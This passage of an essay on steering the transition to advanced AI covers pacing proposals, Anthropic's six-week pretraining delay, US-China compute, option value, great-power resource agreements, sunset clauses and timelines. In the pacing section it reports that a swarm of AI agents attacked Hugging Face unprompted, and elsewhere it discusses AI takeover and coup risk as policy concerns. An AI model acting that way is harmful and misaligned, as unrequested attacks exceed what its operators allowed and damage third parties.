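A slower transition would have mixed effects on how economic gains are divided. A worker who saves $20,000 a year at a 5% return has $41,000 after two years and about $1.3 million after thirty, so a slow transition would let many more people become owners of capital before their wages disappeared. But gradual job losses may produce a weaker political response. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the United States lost 2 to 2.4 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011, and most of the affected workers got little help. When COVID closed businesses in March 2020, Congress passed about $2.2 trillion of relief within the month. Helping was easier because most people expected the closures to be temporary, but also because so many people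 lost their income at once.

Slow growth would greatly reduce the advantage of moving first in space. If industry doubled every ten years, a country that started six months before an equal rival would end up with 51% of the available resources, compared with 98% if industry doubled every month. Countries would also have time for negotiations as long as those over the law of the sea. But slower growth wouldn't make distant star systems easier to take back once someone had settled them, so if governments never agreed on a rule, the first division could still last.

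A slower transition could help or harm digital minds. Scientists would have longer to study consciousness before companies ran billions of systems that might have minds. If a country gave AI instances the vote by mistake, and the number of instances doubled every year instead of every week, human voters would have about seven years to reverse the decision instead of seven weeks. But companies would also have decades to build an industry around treating AI systems as property. If those systems could suffer, they would keep suffering while people debated how to treat them.

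A slower transition also makes people wait longer for the benefits of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

### What a deliberate delay buys

Amodei nevertheless called in September 2026 for companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of more capable AI. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The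 value of a delay therefore depends on when it happens and how people use it.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment.

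Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Six weeks may seem more significant because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities will be postponed.

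Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that such waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger policy, in which auditors check how companies use their chips and the share that goes to making AI more capable is capped.

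| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
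| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its takeoff model, so they would share any mistakes in it. They also measure only how much later a capability arrives. Six weeks of work by 100 more people on security and alignment could be worth more than a 2-day delay suggests.

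Even so, none of these measures would turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. A year is shorter than the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Larsen and Dean think their proposal is probably insufficient, and want governments to use the extra year to agree on something more durable.

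Companies could instead slow down only when a model seemed dangerous, which would delay harmless progress less. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that this may be too late. Researchers also don't yet know how to show convincingly that a model powerful enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would face strong pressure to accept weak arguments.

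### Can the United States afford to slow down?

The usual political objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

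Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has room to slow frontier AI research because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He wants companies to do less of this research but keep selling and using AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's research with under 30% of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

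Parrack thinks companies might not even lose time overall by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. He also points out that a lead is of little use if spies can steal the models, and slower research would give companies time to improve their security.

The size of the American advantage is uncertain, but Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts it at about seven to one. How each country distributes its chips may matter more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. But in its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's computing power into a single national project, giving that project at least as much as OpenAI.

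Parrack's argument also applies better to the country than to any one company. If Anthropic used most of its chips for safety and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic could lose its place near the front, whatever China did. Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, but notes that some kinds of coordination would raise legal problems without government support. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example from the front of the race encourages others to race too.

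Lifland doubts that the United States could slow down enough by itself, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

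### Starting earlier to spread the change out

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that starting an intelligence explosion earlier could spread the change over a longer period. AI researchers run on chips, and the world has more chips every year, so an earlier explosion would begin with fewer AI researchers. If the available hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, starting two years earlier means starting with about a sixth as many AI researchers. Research would begin at about a quarter of the speed, by the estimate of duplicated work that MacAskill and Moorhouse use elsewhere.

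The same reasoning counts against some kinds of pause. If companies stopped improving AI for a year but kept buying chips, research after the pause would start about twice as fast as it would have without one. Larsen and Dean's cap could have a similar effect when it ended. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so lifting a 15% cap would let it more than quadruple that research at once. Limiting chip production or lifting the cap gradually would reduce this problem.

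The main objection to an earlier start is that AI capable of helping someone build a biological weapon or stage a coup would also arrive two years sooner, when companies had weaker security and legislators had passed fewer laws. To start earlier, companies would have to improve their software faster now, which could intensify the race. The advantage of starting earlier would also shrink as factories made more chips. But researchers would have longer to study capable models, which Amodei considers the best source of lessons about safety.

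MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested this in early 2025. Now that Claude leads a substantial part of Anthropic's AI research, companies have much less opportunity to start early.

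## Which decisions to make early and which to leave open

However long the transition takes, people will have to choose which questions to settle first. They will know more after an intelligence explosion, which is a reason to wait. But by then someone else may have made some of the choices for them, and some agreements may no longer be possible.

### The value of waiting

Economists first made the case for waiting with forests and wild rivers in mind. Clearing an old forest for farming can't be undone, but a government that waits can still clear it next year, when it may know more about what lives there. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced the idea now called quasi-option value, or simply option value. It is the expected gain from being able to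 learn something before making an irreversible choice, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves it out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that even a government with no dislike of risk, which cares only about the average result, should take it into account.

Suppose a government could adopt a permanent rule for dividing up the asteroids. The rule is equally likely to be sound, in which case it is worth +100, or unsound, in which case it is worth −80. Adopting it now has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10, which is better than never adopting it. If the government first finds out whether the rule is sound, it can adopt the rule only if it is. That has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, so the option value is 50 − 10 = 40.

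While the government waits, it may lose its chance to choose, for instance because a rival claims the asteroids. If a lost chance is worth nothing and the probability of losing it is q, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − q). This is more than 10 if q is below 80%.

That threshold is high because the example assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the evidence is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 32, and the government should accept a risk of up to 69%. If the evidence is right 60% of the time, the acceptable risk drops to 29%. Evidence that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the government would do better to adopt the rule even after an unfavourable result.

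Losing the chance could also be worse than having no rule. If the rival's claim would be worth −40 to everyone else, the government should accept at most a 44% risk of losing the chance, even with perfect evidence. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a similar problem with climate change. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime. Delaying protections for digital minds could also do permanent harm.

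Waiting helps only if people learn something while they wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the original result favoring delay assumes information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. That seems roughly right for the science of consciousness, which can advance while legislators wait. It seems wrong for companies run by AI, because nobody will learn how such companies behave if governments ban all of them. People would learn more from a small trial that a government can end.

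### Learning faster and losing the chance faster

An intelligence explosion would speed up both research, which favours waiting, and rivals, which favours acting now. Suppose researchers would take ten years on average to find out whether the asteroid rule is sound, and the chance to adopt it would last twenty years on average. If each event has the same chance of happening every month until it happens, researchers have a 20/(10 + 20), or two-thirds, chance of finishing in time. Waiting is then worth two thirds of 50, or about 33.

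| What speeds up | Average time to learn | Average time until the chance disappears | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 20 years | 33 |
| Both, tenfold | 1 year | 2 years | 33 |
| Learning only, tenfold | 1 year | 20 years | 48 |
| Rivals tenfold, learning twofold | 5 years | 2 years | 14 |
| Rivals only, tenfold | 10 years | 2 years | 8 |

Adopting the rule at once is worth 10, so it is the better choice only in the last row. In general, the government should act now if the chance disappears more than four times as fast as researchers learn.

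AI would probably speed up some kinds of learning far more than others. It might work out within months how hard it would be to capture a defended star system, but learning how people's lives turn out when they no longer need to work would take much longer. Waiting therefore makes most sense for choices that depend on science and that nobody can yet take away, such as how to divide distant stars. It makes least sense for choices that could be lost within weeks, such as whether one executive may have sole use of a company's best model.

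### Agreements that are possible only under uncertainty

Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some of the most valuable agreements about the future are possible only while nobody knows who will win, just as homeowners can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. Moorhouse assumes that each country's utility, meaning how much it values an outcome, rises with the logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble then has an expected utility of ½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = 2, which makes it worth the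 same to each country as a certain 100 units, one-fiftieth of what the equal split provides.

A country with probability p of winning values the gamble at 10^(4p) units. It prefers an equal split, which gives it 5,000 units, if p is below about 92%. Both countries therefore prefer an equal split only if each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they could still agree on an unequal split, but a country with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of the total.

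Moorhouse measures the joint gain from an agreement as what is left of the 10,000 units after each country receives enough to give up the gamble. This is 9,800 units at even odds, about 6,000 at 90 to 10, and under 900 at 99 to 1. If both countries know that next year's results will make one of them a 90% favourite, but not which one, they would lose more than a third of the gain by waiting for the results. Moorhouse shows that in this model delay reduces the expected gain whatever the starting odds.

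The result depends heavily on how leaders value resources. If utility rises with the square root of resources instead of the logarithm, the even gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and both countries prefer an even split only if each has between about a 30% and a 70% chance of winning. A ruler who wanted the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first would gain nothing from the agreement. The model also assumes that the two countries agree about the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, then even with logarithmic utility each would demand at least 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no split would satisfy both.

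Individuals could make similar agreements. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, at even odds. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob has logarithmic utility, so he would accept a guaranteed 31.6 units instead. If Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units in a boom and she agrees to give him 8 otherwise, her average rises to 66 and the guaranteed amount he would accept rises to 35.5.

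But people may sign away fortunes they don't understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests testing whether people understand such deals, letting an impartial body cancel badly conceived ones, and perhaps stopping anyone from staking more than 10% of their claim on future resources.

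### Who would enforce the agreement?

Enforcement is the main weakness of an agreement between great powers. A country that becomes sure it can take nearly everything has a strong reason to break its promise and little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Moorhouse proposes several answers.

The two countries could grow in step if each retaliated as soon as the other got slightly ahead. Arms control treaties have worked in a similar way. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear weapons so that the United States and the Soviet Union would both remain vulnerable. This works only if each country can see what the other is building and no single breach would be decisive. A secret advance in AI software could violate both conditions.

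Countries could also start with a narrower agreement, such as one covering only the resources that anyone is likely to use within 20 years, and negotiate again later. This would limit the damage from a bad agreement. However, each country might race to gain the stronger position before negotiations reopened, and the winner could demand most of what the agreement was meant to share.

Moorhouse's more ambitious proposals rely on AI. Each country could put its retaliation under the control of AI systems that would carry it out even if its leaders no longer wanted to. It could also install systems that would damage its own economy or army if it broke the agreement. The two countries could instead build an impartial, AI-run military together to enforce the terms. They might also merge some government functions, as European countries did with trade policy and later their currencies, so that neither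 could easily manage without the other.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. Timing seems to be the hardest problem. The agreement is most useful while the odds are still close to even, which is probably before anyone can build AI that both governments would trust with an army. A joint army that nobody could overrule would itself be a lock-in event. The two governments might do better to sign a modest agreement early and add stronger enforcement as they learn how to verify it.

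*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), an online discussion, includes several proposals for agreements. Oscar Delaney would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligence together, because he worries that rivals who divided the universe might still fight over it. Michael Dickens thinks countries that could cooperate so closely should instead agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to interpret them fairly. That would reduce the danger of locking in a mistake, but the more powerful country could interpret the principles to suit itself.

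### Leaving everything else to superintelligence

Another response is to work on alignment now and leave every other problem until later. A misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the other problems much better than people can today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with part of this. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will contribute little once AI can search far faster. Advanced nanotechnology and ways to reshape human preferences will probably also arrive late, so a few experts may be enough for now. But they think the argument fails for several of the most important decisions.

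Some problems will arise before superintelligence can help. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or a company. Superintelligence might arrive a year later, perfectly aligned with the people who had seized power, and nobody else could use it to restore the old constitution.

The chance to prevent other problems comes early, well before they arise. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many robot soldiers they build later. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but that agreement will weaken once it becomes clear which group could do so.

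People also have to decide who will receive superintelligent advice and how the AI adviser will behave. If only the heads of a few companies have access, nobody else will be able to check what they do with it. A politician whose adviser helps with any legal scheme will make different decisions from one whose adviser raises objections. Work done now could also make good advice available sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months could matter greatly, for example if AI that can detect a new kind of threat arrives before the threat does.

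*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty passed now could be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligence. This is a good argument against dividing the stars today, but a much weaker one against a treaty that temporarily stops anyone from claiming them, because such a treaty would preserve the chance to write the better one.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best possible futures would look like, so committing to one now would be a great mistake. He would instead aim for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Such a world would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making large decisions. People could agree on much of this without agreeing on where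 society should end up.

For the four choices, this reasoning suggests a rough division:

| Choice | Settle early | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the leading AI project | Who may use the best internal models, and which orders military AI must refuse | How to govern the world after superintelligence |
| Economic gains | Wide ownership of capital, while workers can still bargain for it | Each person's and country's final share |
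| Resources of space | A temporary ban on large claims and interstellar missions | Who receives which star systems |
| Status of digital minds | Cheap protections, and keeping copies of old models | Votes and permanent property rights |

The decisions in the middle column could still be wrong. Wide ownership, for instance, will favour whoever counts as a citizen or an employee when the shares are handed out. But a later government could correct most of these mistakes more easily than it could take back a star system or a vote.

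### Expiry dates, reviews, conditions and temporary bans

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, which is about how long a typical constitution has lasted since then.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a successful example of starting with temporary terms. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent terms five years later, which took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

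Temporary laws are also common within countries. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, writes that most legislation Congress enacts has a limited duration. American states often set laws and regulatory boards to expire, typically after four to twelve years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*. Officials usually review the law or board first and recommend whether to keep it, change it or let it lapse. Underhill and Ayres (2022) argue that expiry dates affect whether legislators can reach a compromise, and cite earlier research suggesting that bills with expiry dates are more likely to pass. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that expiry dates lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process.

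The policy that returns when a law lapses matters as much as the date it lapses. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return, not on the temporary policy. Suppose Congress bans military AI that is loyal to one person. A president who wanted such AI would have to persuade both houses to repeal a permanent ban, but would only have to stop one house from renewing a ban that expired after five years.

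MacAskill's proposal to put expiry dates on all major laws therefore seems too broad. Expiry dates suit laws that give someone new power, such as emergency powers or property rights for AI systems, because anyone who wants to keep such a law then has to win support for it again. Laws that protect against the abuse of power should usually stay in force while people review them. Even for new powers, an expiry date works only if the people or AI systems that received them can't control the vote on renewal.

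MacAskill also suggests measuring a law's life by how much computation the world has done, so that it would expire sooner if AI progress sped up. Suppose a law lasts until the world has done twenty times as much AI computation as it now does in a year. The law would last twenty years if the rate of computation stayed constant, a little over three years if the rate grew 2.5-fold a year, and 20 months if it grew tenfold a year. Twenty months may be too short for a legislature to write a replacement. AI companies could also make a law they disliked expire sooner by using more chips.

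A review clause keeps a rule in force unless people decide to change it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed its members to call for a review after 30 years, partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. No country has called for one, and in 1991 the members strengthened the arrangement by agreeing to ban mining.

Conditional commitments, such as the Windfall Clause, take effect only if a certain event happens, so the people who write them have to define that event well. For example, MacAskill suggests that limits on claiming resources in space could begin when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Forethought has published an estimate that it is already at 0.6%. If it grew 8% a year faster than the rest of the economy, it would pass 1% in under seven years, perhaps because of satellite internet, and long before anyone mined an asteroid at scale.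 A condition based on the mass of material that companies mine in space would fit the purpose better.

| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends | New powers and rights | Opponents of a good rule only have to block its renewal |
| Review clause | The rule continues | Protections against abuse | A review may change nothing |
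| Conditional commitment | The rule begins when the event occurs | Problems that may never arise | People may choose the wrong event or dispute whether it has happened |
| Temporary ban | The activity becomes legal on a set date | Actions that nobody can undo | Rivals may prepare to race when the ban ends |

Negotiators can combine these devices. For example, a ban on interstellar missions could last 20 years, continue for another 20 unless most countries voted to end it, and require a review if AI greatly improved our understanding of how to govern distant colonies. Member countries could then change their minds, but no single country could end the ban by refusing to attend a meeting.

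### How timelines change the value of preparing now

An intelligence explosion that begins in 2027 calls for different preparations from one that begins in 2045. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They expect a later start to bring a slower takeoff, partly because software research, the fastest source of improvement, is likely to be automated first. If better software alone isn't enough, progress will depend more on designing and manufacturing chips, which takes longer.

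They ask how much good a given effort would do in each scenario, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. For work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover, they multiply the reduction in risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover. For work that improves such a future, they multiply the improvement by the chance that no takeover happens.

To compare the futures, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and reflecting and cooperating well afterwards. Taylor's estimates for 2035 were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to about 0.27, compared with 0.21 for 2027 and 0.14 for 2045. (Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) MacAskill's results were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027, 0.068 for 2035 and 0.043 for 2045, but 2035 was again the best.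 Both thought that an early start would make a coup more likely, because takeoff would be faster, and that a late start would make China more likely to dominate.

On these figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated by 2035 does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI research is automated by 2027. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may achieve the larger reduction. Donors may do more good in the 2035 scenario, because new organisations need time to grow before they can spend large amounts well.

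Most decisions about space and digital minds concern how to improve a future without a takeover. For work of this kind, they tentatively favour focusing on scenarios in which AI takes more than ten years to arrive, because society would then be more likely to avoid a takeover and researchers would have longer to discover which decisions matter. Preventing coups may be an exception, because the risk it could reduce is larger if AI comes early. Taylor estimates that if the United States gains a decisive advantage, the risk of a coup there is 22% in the 2027 scenario, 10% in the 2035 scenario and 7% in the 2045 scenario.

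MacAskill and Taylor call the numbers rough guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 look best. They made the estimates before AI began to lead a substantial part of Anthropic's research, a change that makes an early start seem more likely. But opinion is still divided. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord argues for planning around a broad range of dates and says transformative AI is likely a decade away.

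Uncertainty about dates is a reason to begin with preparations that take effect quickly and waste little if AI arrives late. A company needs only days to change who may use its best internal model, and a legislature can draft an emergency law before it needs one. Slower work has to begin now to be ready in time. If countries signed a first agreement today and took as long as Intelsat's members to reach a permanent one, the permanent treaty would be ready by the end of 2035, but not by the end of 2027.
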